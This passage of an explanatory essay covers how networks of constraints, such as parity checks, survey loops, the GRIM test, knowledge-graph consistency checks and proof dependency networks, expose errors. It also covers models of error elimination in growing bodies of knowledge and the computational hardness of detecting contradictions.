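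Three errors can pass. There are 35 ways to choose three wrong places out of seven, and 7 of them satisfy every check. That is one in five, which is worse than the one in eight for a random error. The checks also miss 7 of the 35 errors in four places, as well as the single error that changes all seven digits, but they detect every error in five or six. The average over random errors says little about any particular kind of error, and a code's designer has to know which kinds are likely. (Codes with much larger distances make it possible to rewrite a proof so that a few spot checks will probably expose a mistake.)

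### Errors that no check can detect

A pattern of claims is *valid* if it satisfies every constraint in the network. The true pattern is valid because facts cannot contradict each other. An error changes the true pattern into a different one. The checks miss the error exactly when the new pattern is also valid, so an undetectable error is the difference between two valid patterns.

In Hamming's code, 0000000 and 1110000 are both valid, so an error that flips all of the first three digits is undetectable. In a height network, the undetectable errors are those that cancel round every loop. In the example of the politicians, moving one of them to the other party changes three reports and leaves all six consistent. If a journalist gets exactly those three wrong, comparing the reports with each other will never reveal the mistake. One or two wrong reports would always produce a contradiction.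 With ten politicians and all 45 reports, at least nine reports have to be wrong in a coordinated way before the errors can go undetected. A dense network therefore exposes any single false report, and the smallest set of errors that can escape detection grows with the number of connections.

Parity checks and height loops miss the same errors whatever the facts are, but the errors that other constraints miss depend on the facts. If a man was in Albany at nine, a false claim that he was in Brooklyn then contradicts the fact that he was in Albany. If he was in Chicago, the false claim is compatible with the true claim that he wasn't in Albany, so some other fact is needed to expose it.

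An extra check helps detect an otherwise undetectable error only if one of the two patterns fails it. In Farrell's election crossword, a single clue that fitted only CAT or only BAT would have been enough to rule out one of the two solutions.

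## When few of the claims are verified

Surveyors can use a loop of height differences to check one measurement only if all the others in the loop have been taken. Likewise, a constraint on ordinary claims can't be used to check one of them until someone has verified the others. For example, the jagged pebble could expose a lie only to someone who knew what waves do to stones.

### How coverage grows

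A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates how much this matters. Suppose each claim appears in *d* constraints, and a constraint is usable only if people have verified *k* other claims in it. Suppose also that they have verified a share *v* of all claims, spread randomly across the network.

All *k* claims in a constraint are then verified with probability *v*^*k*. If a claim's constraints have no other claims in common, the chance that none of them is usable is (1 − *v*^*k*)^*d*. The chance of at least one usable check, which is also the expected coverage of the network, is therefore

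1 − (1 − *v*^*k*)^*d*.

The table gives this coverage for claims with ten constraints each.

| Share of claims verified | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 89% | 34% | 8% |
| 30% | 97% | 61% | 24% |
| 50% | over 99% | 94% | 74% |

In the first column, one verified claim is enough to check another, just as one inked crossword entry is enough to check an entry that crosses it. When a check needs two verified claims, coverage starts much lower, then rises steeply. Tripling the verified share from 10 to 30 per cent makes each constraint nine times as likely to be usable, because each of the other two claims is three times as likely to be verified. The average number of usable constraints per claim rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so most claims go from no check to at least one. After that, coverage levels off because newly verified claims mostly provide extra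 checks on claims that already had one.

More constraints can make up for fewer verified claims. With a hundred constraints instead of ten, and *k* = 2, verifying 10 per cent of the claims gives 63 per cent coverage. This helps explain why a document as detailed as the Donation of Constantine was vulnerable, even though Valla knew only a small part of what happened in the fourth century.

A usable check may still miss a falsehood, so coverage is an upper limit on the share of falsehoods that people can catch. If each usable check exposes a false claim only half the time, the chance of catching it at *k* = 2 and *v* = 0.3 falls from 61 to 37 per cent.

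People verify the claims for which they have instruments, records or a reason to care, rather than a random selection. Suppose they have verified half the claims in one half of the network and a tenth in the other, and that no constraint links the two halves. The overall share verified is still 30 per cent, but coverage (at *k* = 2) is now 94 per cent in one half and 10 per cent in the other, an average of 52 per cent instead of 61. If false claims are equally common in both halves and a usable check always exposes a false claim, about 94 per cent of the falsehoods that survive will be in the poorly verified half.

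Clustering can also raise average coverage. If people can verify only a tenth of all claims, scattering the verified claims across the network gives a coverage of 10 per cent. If the verified claims are all in one fifth of the network, half the claims there are verified and coverage there is 94 per cent, which makes the average 19 per cent. Clustering helps when verified claims are scarce because each check needs two of them. However, it leaves the other four fifths of the network without any checks.

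### Impossible averages

Psychologists often ask people for whole-number answers, such as a rating from 1 to 7, and publish only the average. *The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) describes a way to check such an average without seeing the answers. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means".

If *n* people each give a whole-number answer, the sum of their answers is a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/*n*. Suppose an article reports a mean of 3.47 from 20 people. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so 3.47 is impossible. In the model, *k* is 2, because the reader must know that 20 people answered and that every answer was a whole number.

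The test gets weaker as the number of people grows. With 20 people, a mean can have only 20 of the 100 possible endings from .00 to .99, so a mean with random decimals fails four times out of five. With 50 people, it fails half the time. With 100 or more people, every mean with two decimals is possible. For example, 3.47 could be 347 divided by 100. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a commentary not yet peer reviewed, warns that a pass is then no evidence that the figure is correct.

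Brown and Heathers examined 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals and could apply the test to 71 of them. Of those, 36 contained at least one mean that appeared inconsistent, and 16 contained more than one. The other 189 articles may have had just as many mistakes, but the test could not detect them.

An inconsistent mean shows that the mean, the number of people or the assumption about whole numbers is wrong, but it doesn't show which, and it doesn't prove fraud. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, a mean of 3.47 is possible, because 66 / 19 rounds to 3.47. With 16 people, a mean of 3.4 is possible if the researchers rounded to one decimal, but impossible if they dropped the zero from 3.40. According to *Tools of the data detective*, a review of methods for finding anomalies in psychological data, carelessness is the likely explanation for an inconsistent mean and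 dishonesty a rare one.

The commentary describes a dispute in which the whole-number assumption was wrong. Wisman and Shrira had reported experiments suggesting that men can smell women's sexual arousal, and a critic, Sakaluk, found several means that looked impossible. Wisman and Shrira replied that each score combined two or three ratings of the same odour. The correct divisor was therefore two or three times the number of participants, which made some of the "impossible" means possible. *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature* (Pleunes, 2025) reports that Brown and Heathers had made the same mistake with one of the articles they tested.

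Another of the commentary's examples is harder to judge. A trial of relaxation for cancer patients measured self-esteem with eight yes-or-no questions and reported means of 5.67 and 5.77 for groups of 40. The nearest possible values are 5.675 and 5.775, which normally round up to 5.68 and 5.78. Someone who cut off the third decimal instead of rounding would get the printed figures, so these mismatches alone are weak evidence of anything worse than truncation. The article was later retracted after concerns about its data and p-values.

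Several articles about the same data allow more checks than a single article does. In *Statistical heartburn*, Van der Zee, Anaya and Brown (2017) examined four articles from the Cornell Food and Brand Lab about diners at an Italian restaurant buffet. They compared the means and other statistics with the sample sizes, and each article's claims with those in the other three. They reported over 150 inconsistencies, according to Anaya (2017) in *Statistical infarction*.

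The arithmetic of the GRIM test is simple, but finding the two other claims it needs can be difficult. Pleunes wrote a program that used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to extract means and sample sizes from 40 psychology articles. It flagged 117 means as inconsistent, but only 20 were among the 61 that Brown and Heathers had marked in the same articles. Their marks were incomplete, so some of the other 97 may be real errors, but the program often treated measurements with decimals as whole-number answers. It also missed many means in tables and sometimes matched a mean with the wrong sample size. Newer models may do better, but they would still need to find the same facts about each study.

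### Facts with no second path

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between entities, such as "*m* is the sister of *s*". A program can select a few of these facts for a language model to use in answering a question. *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studies two checks on the selected facts that don't rely on the language model's judgement.

The first check tests whether an answer follows from the facts. It is good at detecting when a necessary fact is missing, but not when a fact is false. When the researchers added a false fact to 4,361 selections about family relations, the check still passed 99.9 per cent of them.

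The second check looks for contradictions, much as a surveyor closes a loop. It can judge a link between two entities only if another path connects them. Suppose the graph correctly records that *m* is the sister of *s*, and someone adds the false fact that *s* is the father of *m*. The researchers' program has already counted which relations the graph stores between people joined by a sister link. "Father" is never among them, so the new fact is suspicious.

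Counting doesn't help if the graph never stores a direct relation between the two ends of the path. One group of databases in the study, for example, has no entries for grandparents. If a path makes *g* the grandparent of *c*, and a false fact makes *c* the parent of *g*, the program has nothing to count. Instead, it represents each relation as a vector, a list of numbers, and adds up the vectors along the path. If the step from a child to a parent is *r*, the path from *g* down to *c* adds up to −2*r*, while the false fact gives +*r*. Comparing the two values detected every two-step contradiction that the researchers added to selections from these databases.

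The check detected between 83 and 100 per cent of the added contradictions, depending on their type and the set of questions. Judging each fact by its own plausibility, without comparing it with others, detected at most 1.2 per cent of them in the two question sets used to test that method.

These high rates apply only where the check has something to compare. Most of the added contradictions created a second path by linking two entities that other facts already joined. In the ordinary selections for two sets of questions written by people, only 451 of 17,881 mentions of facts between named entities (2.5 per cent) had a second path. Adding the rule that some relations, such as place of birth, have only one value raised the share that the check could judge to 4.8 per cent.

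The check almost always missed errors that were already in the graph. In 1,132 cases, the researchers replaced one entity in a fact needed for the answer before the program made its selection, and the check flagged only 14. The program selects by following links from the question's topic to an answer, so it follows a false link as readily as a true one, and it rarely picks up a second path that could expose the error.

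Selecting more facts provides more paths, but it did not make the check more useful. For one set of questions, 2.6 per cent of the small selections, which had about 15 facts each, contained a fact with a second path, compared with 92.7 per cent of selections of 100 facts. Yet when the researchers added a reversed fact (such as one making a child its parent's parent) to 165 of these larger selections, the check flagged only 1.2 per cent of them, no more than before. Larger selections contain more combinations of relations that are unusual but true, so a false combination is harder to pick out.

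The check's low false-alarm rate was misleading for a similar reason. The researchers set the check to flag about 1 per cent of consistent selections. Most consistent selections had no second path, and the check flagged none of these. It flagged 27 per cent of the few that had one.

Jwa and colleagues also tested the check on errors that were already in the graph. They gathered more closely connected facts around 25 such errors and 905 correct facts, so that about 95 per cent of each group had a second path. Among the facts it could judge, the check flagged every error and 99.4 per cent of the correct facts, so a flag was almost no evidence that a fact was false. Language models had decided which facts were errors by comparing them with another database, Wikidata. The number of errors varied with the model, but the check failed to separate errors from correct facts whichever model was used.

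### The frontier

One objection to the whole argument is that people verify claims mainly where checking is easy. High coverage in a well-studied region would then say little about the frontier, where most claims are new and a false one has few verified neighbours. (A careful liar has a reason to work there too.)

The objection is correct about averages. Suppose a new claim appears in ten constraints, each linking it to two other new claims, and people have verified 5 per cent of those other claims. The new claim then has about a 2.5 per cent chance of having a usable check, however thoroughly people have tested everything else.

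But some constraints usually connect new claims with old ones. If two of those ten constraints instead lead to a region where people have verified half the claims, the chance rises to about 45 per cent. General claims provide many such connections. The rule that whole numbers add up to a whole number is as well established as anything in science, and it applies equally to an experiment published yesterday, so the GRIM test can expose an impossible mean in a study that nobody has repeated.

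But the claims that such checks can test may not be the ones that matter most. The GRIM test, for example, can find doubtful averages but cannot show whether a drug works. *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, a review that pools the results of animal experiments on a drug, applied the test to 11 studies and found potential inconsistencies in seven. Leaving out all seven made no material difference to the pooled estimates.

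How strongly the absence of a contradiction supports a claim therefore depends on the coverage around that particular claim. Suppose someone gives a new claim a 50 per cent probability of being true, and any usable check would expose it if it were false. If the chance that a usable check exists is 2.5 per cent, finding no contradiction should raise the claim's probability only to about 51 per cent. If that chance is 94 per cent, the claim's probability should rise to about 95 per cent.

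## Networks of inference steps: how errors spread and when they are removed

People usually infer new claims from older ones, so a new claim can be wrong because of a mistake somebody made long before. The risk grows with every step. If each step of a proof has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, all *n* steps are sound with probability 0.999^*n*, which falls below one half at 693 steps. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, trace this argument to David Hume and point out the odd consequence that mathematical knowledge may be less justified than ordinary beliefs.

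A second route to the same conclusion lowers the risk without adding steps. At 1 per cent error per step, a single chain of 20 steps fails 18 per cent of the time. With two chains of 10 steps, each fails 9.6 per cent of the time, but both fail together only 0.9 per cent of the time. As with redundancy in a survey, this holds only if the two routes share no faults.

The gain is larger if the routes also meet along the way. For example, an argument might have ten stages, each with two independent inferences, either of which is enough. A stage fails only if both its inferences do, which happens one time in 10,000, so the whole argument fails 0.1 per cent of the time. It still has only 20 steps, but one faulty step no longer makes the other nine on its route useless.

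Another remedy is to examine every step. *Odds Law* (2026), a preprint on solving hard problems by splitting them into parts, gives a rule for how reliable each step must then be. The overall risk for *N* parts stays below δ if the risk for each part is brought down to δ/*N*. For a 700-step proof and an overall risk of 1 per cent, each step may have a 1 in 70,000 risk of a fault. If the risk per step starts at 1 in 1,000, two independent readings that each find and repair nine faults in ten would reduce it to 1 in 100,000. A proof ten times as long would need only one more reading.

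### Confidence in a network of steps

Real proofs are rarely chains, because they use the same results in many places. Viteri and DeDeo studied 48 proofs that mathematicians built with Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, and four texts written for human readers: Euclid's geometry, Apollonius's *Conics*, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They turned each one into a network that links every claim to the claims it relies on. Most of the Coq networks have more than 10,000 claims, because Coq proofs include steps that people skip. A typical claim relies on only a few others, but a few claims each support hundreds of times as many claims as the average one.

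They then modelled how a reader's confidence spreads through such a network. At any moment the reader either believes or disbelieves each claim, and keeps reconsidering it in light of its neighbours. If the error rate per step is ε, a believed neighbour multiplies the odds of believing the claim by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 at an error rate of 1 per cent and 9 at 10 per cent. A disbelieved neighbour divides the odds by the same number. The reader starts with a weak bias towards belief. The degree of belief in a claim is the share of time the reader spends believing it.

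In this model, conclusions can support their premises, as well as premises supporting conclusions. Viteri and DeDeo call support from a conclusion to its premises *abduction*. When Whitehead and Russell proved that 1 + 1 = 2 in *Principia Mathematica*, nobody had doubted the sum, so the proof mainly gave readers a reason to trust the axioms. Similarly, a researcher whose program contradicts something she is fairly sure of will probably look for a bug in the program first.

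As the error rate falls to roughly 10 per cent per step, the reader's confidence jumps from uncertainty to near-certainty. Viteri and DeDeo call this an *epistemic phase transition*. The table shows how confident the reader becomes at 1 per cent error. For comparison, the last column gives the chance that a single chain with the same number of steps would contain no errors.

| Proof | Claims in the network | Belief in the conclusion | Chance that a chain of that length is sound |
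|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (Coq) | 28,984 | over 0.999 | less than 10⁻¹²⁶ |
| Euclid's geometry (original text) | 475 | over 0.999 | 0.8% |
| Four Colour Theorem (Coq) | 12,407 | 0.989 | less than 10⁻⁵⁴ |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Wiles's text) | 142 | 0.941 | 24% |
| Algorithm for the greatest common divisor (Coq) | 10,792 | 0.932 | less than 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Spinoza's *Ethics* | 572 | 0.906 | 0.3% |

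In 36 of the 48 Coq proofs, the reader ends up more confident of the theorem than of any single step. Where confidence stays lower, Viteri and DeDeo attribute this partly to claims just below the theorem that support nothing else and so have little connection with the rest of the network. The network for Wiles's text lacks the heavily used claims that create many paths between the others because, like most authors writing for people, he doesn't mention common results every time he uses them.

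The number of paths is also why a chain or a tree can't produce the jump. At 10 per cent error, each link reverses the influence one time in ten, so on average it passes on 80 per cent (90 minus 10), and after ten links only 11 per cent is left. In a chain or a tree, only one path connects any two claims, so nothing makes up for this loss. In a network with more connections, the number of paths can grow as fast as the influence along each one shrinks. If the number grew by a quarter with each extra link, the two effects would roughly cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and claims could influence each other at any distance.

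These results don't show that the theorems are true, because the model contains only the network, the error rates and the reader's initial bias. A flawed proof with the same links would produce the same confidence. Viteri and DeDeo accept that mathematicians may come to believe a faulty theorem "incorrectly but explosively". Invalid proofs may have differently shaped networks, but testing this would require a collection of invalid proofs, which Viteri and DeDeo did not have.

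Doubt spreads through the same links as confidence. If the reader starts nearly neutral, parts of the network can get stuck, with every claim in one part believed and every claim in another disbelieved. Proofs consist of modules, groups of claims with many more links to one another than to the rest, and this structure protects the reader. A reader can become sure of one module while still doubting others, and a failure elsewhere does less damage to that module.

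Too much trust in conclusions can also lower certainty. In the model, for a given level of forward support, stronger backward support raises belief in the theorem only up to a point, after which belief starts to fall. The reader's opinion of the conclusion then determines belief in everything below it, so any doubt about the conclusion spreads downwards and even excellent axioms can't correct it. Belief in the theorem also falls if forward support is much too strong for the backward support.

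### Knowledge that grows while people inspect it

Viteri and DeDeo's networks are finished, and nobody in the model finds a faulty claim and withdraws it. Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues (2022), in *Is this correct?*, model a body of knowledge that keeps growing while people look for errors in it. Its units could be scientific papers or pieces of software. Each new unit goes through these steps:

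1. Its creator picks an existing unit to build on, called its parent. The chance of picking a unit is proportional to one plus the number of accepted units that already build on it, a rule known as *preferential attachment*.
2. With probability ε, the creator makes a mistake in deriving the new unit.
3. With probability *p*, the creator looks for errors in the new unit and its ancestors, up to *k* generations back.
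4. If the creator finds a mistake, or reaches a unit that people have already rejected, everyone rejects all the units on the path from there to the new one. Nobody builds on them again.

Step 3 is a "check" in the paper's terms, but *inspection* is clearer here because the step does not compare claims through a constraint. A unit counts as false if its own derivation or any ancestor's is wrong. If nobody inspected anything and a tenth of derivations were wrong, a unit that depended on ten derivations would be true only 35 per cent of the time.

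Rejecting a path leaves its side branches in place. Suppose paper A is wrong, B builds on A, and both C and D build on B. Someone writing paper E, which builds on C, checks back as far as A and finds the mistake. Everyone then rejects A, B, C and E, but D remains accepted until someone who builds on it checks back and notices that B has been rejected. Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues (2024) defend the assumption that side branches remain in *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes*. They argue that a person who finds an error may tell the people who wrote the few papers involved, but won't have time to contact everyone whose work relies on those papers.

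### When the errors die out

In the simplest case, the network starts with one wrong unit and every later derivation is correct, so everything is false because of that single mistake. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove that if *p* is at least 6/7 and *k* is at least 5, people will eventually reject every unit that descends from the mistake.

The proof follows one connected piece of accepted units and gives each unit a weight that doubles with every generation between it and the top of the piece. (The weight also grows with the number of accepted units that build on it.) An inspection that exposes the top unit removes it and moves all the survivors at least one generation closer to a new top, so it at least halves the total weight. Let *D* be the number of units in the piece plus the number of links between them. In a large piece, the next inspection exposes the top with a probability of at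 least *p*(2*k* − 3)/*D*. Growth, meanwhile, adds on average no more than 3/*D* of the total. The total therefore tends to fall if

½*p*(2*k* − 3) ≥ 3.

With *k* = 5 this gives *p* ≥ 6/7. A total that tends downwards and can't settle at any value except zero must eventually reach zero. Small pieces need a separate calculation, which also gives 6/7, so deeper inspections don't lower the threshold this proof can establish. With *k* = 4 the formula would require a probability above 1, and the paper does not settle whether errors can be eliminated at depths of 3 or 4.

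When inspections are rare (*p* below about 1/4), the consequences of the first mistake have a positive probability of surviving forever, even if each inspection goes all the way back to the beginning. This is because more than half of new units attach to a unit that others already build on, and each of these starts a new branch. An inspection removes only one line of descent, so the side branches can keep growing. The paper does not establish which outcome occurs when *p* is between 1/4 and 6/7.

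Frequent inspections can also fail if they are too shallow. At *k* = 2, people look back only as far as the grandparent. Let B be the only unit that builds on the mistaken A, and C the only unit that builds on B. The mistake can be found only if someone else builds directly on B. But newcomers prefer popular units, so B attracts a smaller share of them as C's descendants multiply. The wait can be so long that the average number of units that accumulate below B is infinite. On average, these units contain more than one place where the same delay can occur, so the error can survive forever at any *p* below 1.

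New mistakes make the task harder. Brandenberger and colleagues show that errors can survive forever whenever *p* is below ε. The reason is a simple count. Among the descendants of one mistake, consider the points from which falsehood spreads: wrong derivations that nobody has found, and surviving units whose parent people have rejected. A new unit that joins these descendants adds such a point if its derivation is wrong and its creator doesn't inspect it, which has probability ε(1 − *p*). It removes at most one if its derivation is right and its creator does inspect it, which has probability (1 − ε)*p*. The difference is

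ε(1 − *p*) − (1 − ε)*p* = ε − *p*.

When *p* is below ε, the number of these points grows on average. The depth *k* doesn't appear in the formula, so making inspections deeper can't make up for doing too few.

Checking further back can still limit the spread of errors. For a single initial mistake, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues show that if *p* is at least 12/(2*k* − 3), the largest connected group of surviving false units almost certainly grows no faster than about *t*^0.55, where *t* is the number of units ever added. Its share of all units therefore shrinks towards zero. But if only a tenth of creators check anything (*p* = 0.1), they have to look back at least 62 generations (*k* = 62) to meet this condition.

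When inspections are frequent and deep enough, people eventually reject everything that depends on any given mistake, even though new mistakes keep arriving. For example, suppose a tenth of derivations are wrong (ε = 0.1), nine creators in ten inspect (*p* = 0.9), and they look back five generations. These values satisfy the conditions in *Is this correct?*, and by its formula the average number of accepted false units is at most ε(1 − *p*)/(1 − ε) times the number of true ones, or about 1.1 for every 100. This limit on the ratio stays the same as the body of knowledge grows.

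Readers also found and corrected errors in the mathematics behind these results. In a revised version of their paper, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues thank Brandenberger and another reader for spotting mistakes in an earlier version, and two more readers for correcting errors in the proofs. Brandenberger's paper builds on theirs.

### Several parents, imperfect inspections and sabotage

Most scientific papers rely on more than one earlier result. Brandenberger and colleagues allow a unit to have several parents. They also replace preferential attachment with a wide family of rules, including one that makes every accepted unit equally likely to be a parent. Inspections that are frequent and deep enough still eliminate the effects of every mistake, even if a saboteur places some of the units and chooses their parents and whether they are wrong, as long as this happens rarely enough.

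Several parents can make shallow inspections effective. In the case with a single initial mistake, the distance from a new unit to the nearest exposed or exposable error depends on whichever parent is closest to one. The more parents a unit has, the more likely it is that a short look back will reach an error. With preferential attachment and a depth of 2, their formula guarantees elimination if people inspect each parent's line with a probability of at least 7/8 for units with four parents, or 4/5 for units with five. (They seem to count depth slightly differently from Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, so a depth of 2 may reach one generation further here.)

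They have not proved that extra parents help in this way when new mistakes keep arriving, although their simulations suggest it. Extra parents also make a unit more likely to inherit an error. If a tenth of accepted units are false, the chance is 10 per cent with one randomly chosen parent and 41 per cent with five.

Errors can survive forever, whatever the values of *p* and *k*, if the chance of building on a unit rises at least as fast as the cube of the number of accepted units that already build on it. Nearly all new units then probably build on one very popular unit, and if that unit is too far from the original error, their inspections never reach the error.

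The elimination results still hold when inspectors miss some mistakes. If an inspector who reaches a mistake recognises it with probability *q*, independently on each attempt, then *pq* replaces *p* in the results. For example, if 95 per cent of creators inspect and they recognise nine mistakes in ten, the effective rate is 85.5 per cent, just below 6/7 (about 85.7 per cent). The guarantee for units with one parent then no longer applies, although the errors may still die out.

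### From inspections to contradictions

These theorems support one part of the checking argument. They show that limited work on each new claim can keep errors rare, however large the network grows, if people can usually recognise a mistake when they look at it.

But they do not show that contradictions would let people recognise it. In both papers, an inspector can see directly whether a unit's derivation is wrong, as if someone had reworked the proof or repeated the experiment. The inspector does not compare the unit with other claims, and the models contain no constraints that a false unit could violate.

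The result for imperfect inspections usually does not fill this gap. The effective rate would again be *pq* if each comparison with verified claims had a fresh chance *q* of exposing a mistake. But whether a false claim conflicts with what people know usually stays the same from one comparison to the next. When 61 per cent of claims have a usable check, as in one of the earlier examples, the other 39 per cent cannot be checked this way no matter how often people try. A hundred biographers could look for a conflict with the made-up count of Jane Austen's sentences, and none would find one.

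Comparisons can also mislead people into rejecting a true claim. That can't happen in these models, because an inspector never mistakes a sound derivation for a faulty one. The models also count every unit that descends from a mistake as false, but a conclusion can be true even though its proof is faulty. An inspector could find the fault by reworking the proof, but not by only comparing the conclusion with other true claims, because a true conclusion doesn't contradict any of them.

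## The cost of finding a contradiction

An inspector who reworks a derivation checks one claim at a time. Finding contradictions requires comparing claims with one another, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of claims. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* claims, which is 435 pairs for 30 claims and 4,950 for 100. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates which imply that the English Wikipedia contains roughly 2.4 billion facts. Comparing every pair would take about 90,000 years at a million comparisons a second.

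Testing a single new claim takes far less work, at most one comparison with each of the others. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*, call this a "one versus many" problem, as opposed to "many versus many". In practice people compare a claim only with a few others that seem relevant. Professional fact-checkers do this by reconciling a claim with a web of sources they already accept, according to an ethnography that Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) discuss in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking. This avoids nearly all the comparisons, but fact-checkers will miss a conflict with any source they did not think to open, as Valla missed the passage in Jerome about Constantine's baptism.

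Putting material in order also saves work. Suppose someone has two copies of a book, each divided into 1,000 passages, and wants to find the passages that appear in only one copy. If both copies are in the same order, 1,000 comparisons are enough. If the passages are shuffled, there are a million possible comparisons. *No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of tasks to separate problems where the work grows in proportion to the amount of text from those where it grows with the square of that amount.

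### Contradictions among three or more claims

Comparing every pair can still miss a contradiction. Suppose three people make these claims:

- Jane is taller than Martha.
- Martha is taller than Karen.
- Karen is taller than Jane.

Any two of them can be true together, but all three can't. To find every contradiction of this kind among 100 claims, a searcher would have to examine 161,700 groups of three. Some contradictions, like the one about the three murder suspects, involve four claims.

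Checking every group of claims up to a fixed size can miss a contradiction, however large that size is. Suppose ten guests sat at nine tables, and for each pair of guests there is a claim that they sat at different tables. Any 44 of these 45 claims can be true together, because the two guests in the remaining claim could have shared a table, but all 45 can't. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a similar construction to prove that a set of claims can be inconsistent even though every pair in it is consistent.

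The other example is a parity check like the one on the loop of politicians. Changing any one report in such a loop makes a consistent set inconsistent or an inconsistent set consistent, so someone who has read all but one of the reports still can't tell whether the set is consistent.

Contradictions among several claims also occur in real text. Semnani and colleagues found a Wikipedia article that dated the first decipherable sentence in Egyptian to the 28th century BC. A second said the oldest deciphered sentence was on a seal impression from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dated that impression to about 2690 BC, in the 27th century. A reader needs the second article to see that the other two are about the same sentence.

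### Why there is no fast method for every case

The following four claims about a meeting put into words a logical formula from Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*:

1. If Xena attended, so did Will.
2. Will or Yusuf attended, or both did.
3. If Yusuf attended, so did Xena.
4. If Zoe attended, so did Xena or Yusuf, or both.

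Each of the four people either attended or didn't, which gives 16 combinations. Five of these satisfy all four claims, and Will attended in all five. The claim that he stayed away therefore contradicts the others, although it is compatible with any two of the first three.

Listing the combinations works for four people, but each further person doubles the list, and for 100 people it would have more than 10³⁰ entries. The general problem, called *satisfiability*, is to decide whether claims built from simple statements with "and", "or" and "not" can all be true together. It is *NP-complete*, which means that a combination that works can be confirmed quickly, and that every other problem whose solutions are quick to confirm can be translated into this one. A method that was fast for every set of claims would therefore also be fast for thousands of other problems with no known fast solution,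 and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Proving a contradiction may be harder than proving consistency. One working combination proves that a set is consistent, but proving a contradiction requires showing that no combination works, and nobody knows a short way to do that in every case.

Contradictions become harder to find when claims leave several possibilities open. Claims 1 to 3 involve only two people each, so they are quick to test. Suppose Will stayed away. Then Yusuf attended (claim 2), so Xena attended (claim 3), so Will attended (claim 1), which is a contradiction. Each step left only one possibility. A claim about three people, such as claim 4, can leave two possibilities after the reader has ruled out one. The reader then has to try both, and with many such claims the number of trials multiplies. Satisfiability can be solved quickly when every claim involves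 two simple statements, but it is NP-complete when every claim involves three.

A checker with many verified claims avoids much of this difficulty. Someone who already knows who attended the meeting can test each of the four claims without trying different combinations of attendees. Verifying more claims therefore makes contradictions easier to find and more claims checkable. Some constraints are also easy to check when much is unknown. Surveyors can test a huge network of heights because their constraints are sums, and checking the loop of politicians takes only counting, provided that someone has all the reports. NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and programs for solving satisfiability problems often succeed on very large sets of claims that arise in practice.

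Claims about every or some member of a group can be harder still to check. Logicians express these in first-order logic, and in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure can decide, for every set of such claims, whether the set is consistent. Such claims can describe a computer program. One claim gives the program's starting state, others give the rules by which each state leads to the next, and the last is that the program never stops. These claims contradict one another if the program stops, but are consistent if it runs forever, because then they are all true of it. A procedure that could always decide consistency could therefore decide whether any given program stops, and Turing proved that no procedure can do that.

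This limit affects only the ability to confirm that claims are consistent. If a set of first-order claims is inconsistent, a systematic search through their consequences will eventually reach a contradiction. If the set is consistent, the search may never end, and the searcher can't always know whether a contradiction is still to come.

### From local agreement to the whole

Huntsman and colleagues propose judging small groups of claims first, then using a mathematical structure called a *sheaf* to check whether the whole is consistent. A sheaf records which data are possible in each small region and how the regions overlap. If the data chosen for each region agree wherever regions overlap, they fit together into exactly one description of the whole.

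In the example of the three women, each claim is a region, and its possible data are the pairs of heights that would make it true. The first claim is true if Jane is 170 centimetres tall and Martha is 165, and the second is true if Martha is 165 and Karen is 160. Both pairs give Martha the same height, so they fit together. But the third claim is true only if Karen is taller than Jane, so any pair that satisfies it must give at least one of them a different height. Choosing other heights moves the disagreement to another woman but doesn't remove it. Huntsman and colleagues compare this kind of failure to the Penrose triangle, a drawing of three joined bars in which each corner looks possible but the whole object is impossible.

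The size of the disagreement matters too. If all three women are nearly the same height, small measurement errors could have produced the three claims. But if each claim said "at least five centimetres taller", the differences round the loop would add up to at least 15 centimetres instead of zero, which is too large to be measurement error. Sheaf theory measures the disagreement with the *consistency radius*, which is much like the gap left when a surveyor's loop fails to close.

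The method still depends on the local judgements. Huntsman and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) rate pairs of claims from 0 for inconsistent to 10 for consistent, 100 times per pair. Three of the pairs came from a set that is inconsistent only as a whole: the earth is flat, the earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. The models sometimes gave a lower rating to the pair "flat planets have red skies" and "the earth is flat", which the researchers interpret as a trace of the hidden contradiction. But those two claims are consistent with each other, and someone who looked only at low ratings might reject one of them without considering the colour of the earth's sky.

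Sheaves don't avoid the difficulty of the search either. Finding every way to satisfy a set of claims is a sheaf calculation, so the calculation is hard whenever that problem is. Huntsman and colleagues warn that if too many groups of claims overlap too heavily, nobody could feasibly check whether they are consistent. In a network without loops, a searcher can pass from each claim to its neighbours and find any contradiction in one sweep. Loops provide many of the checks the argument relies on, but they can also force the searcher to try many combinations.

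### Proofs that a few random checks can test

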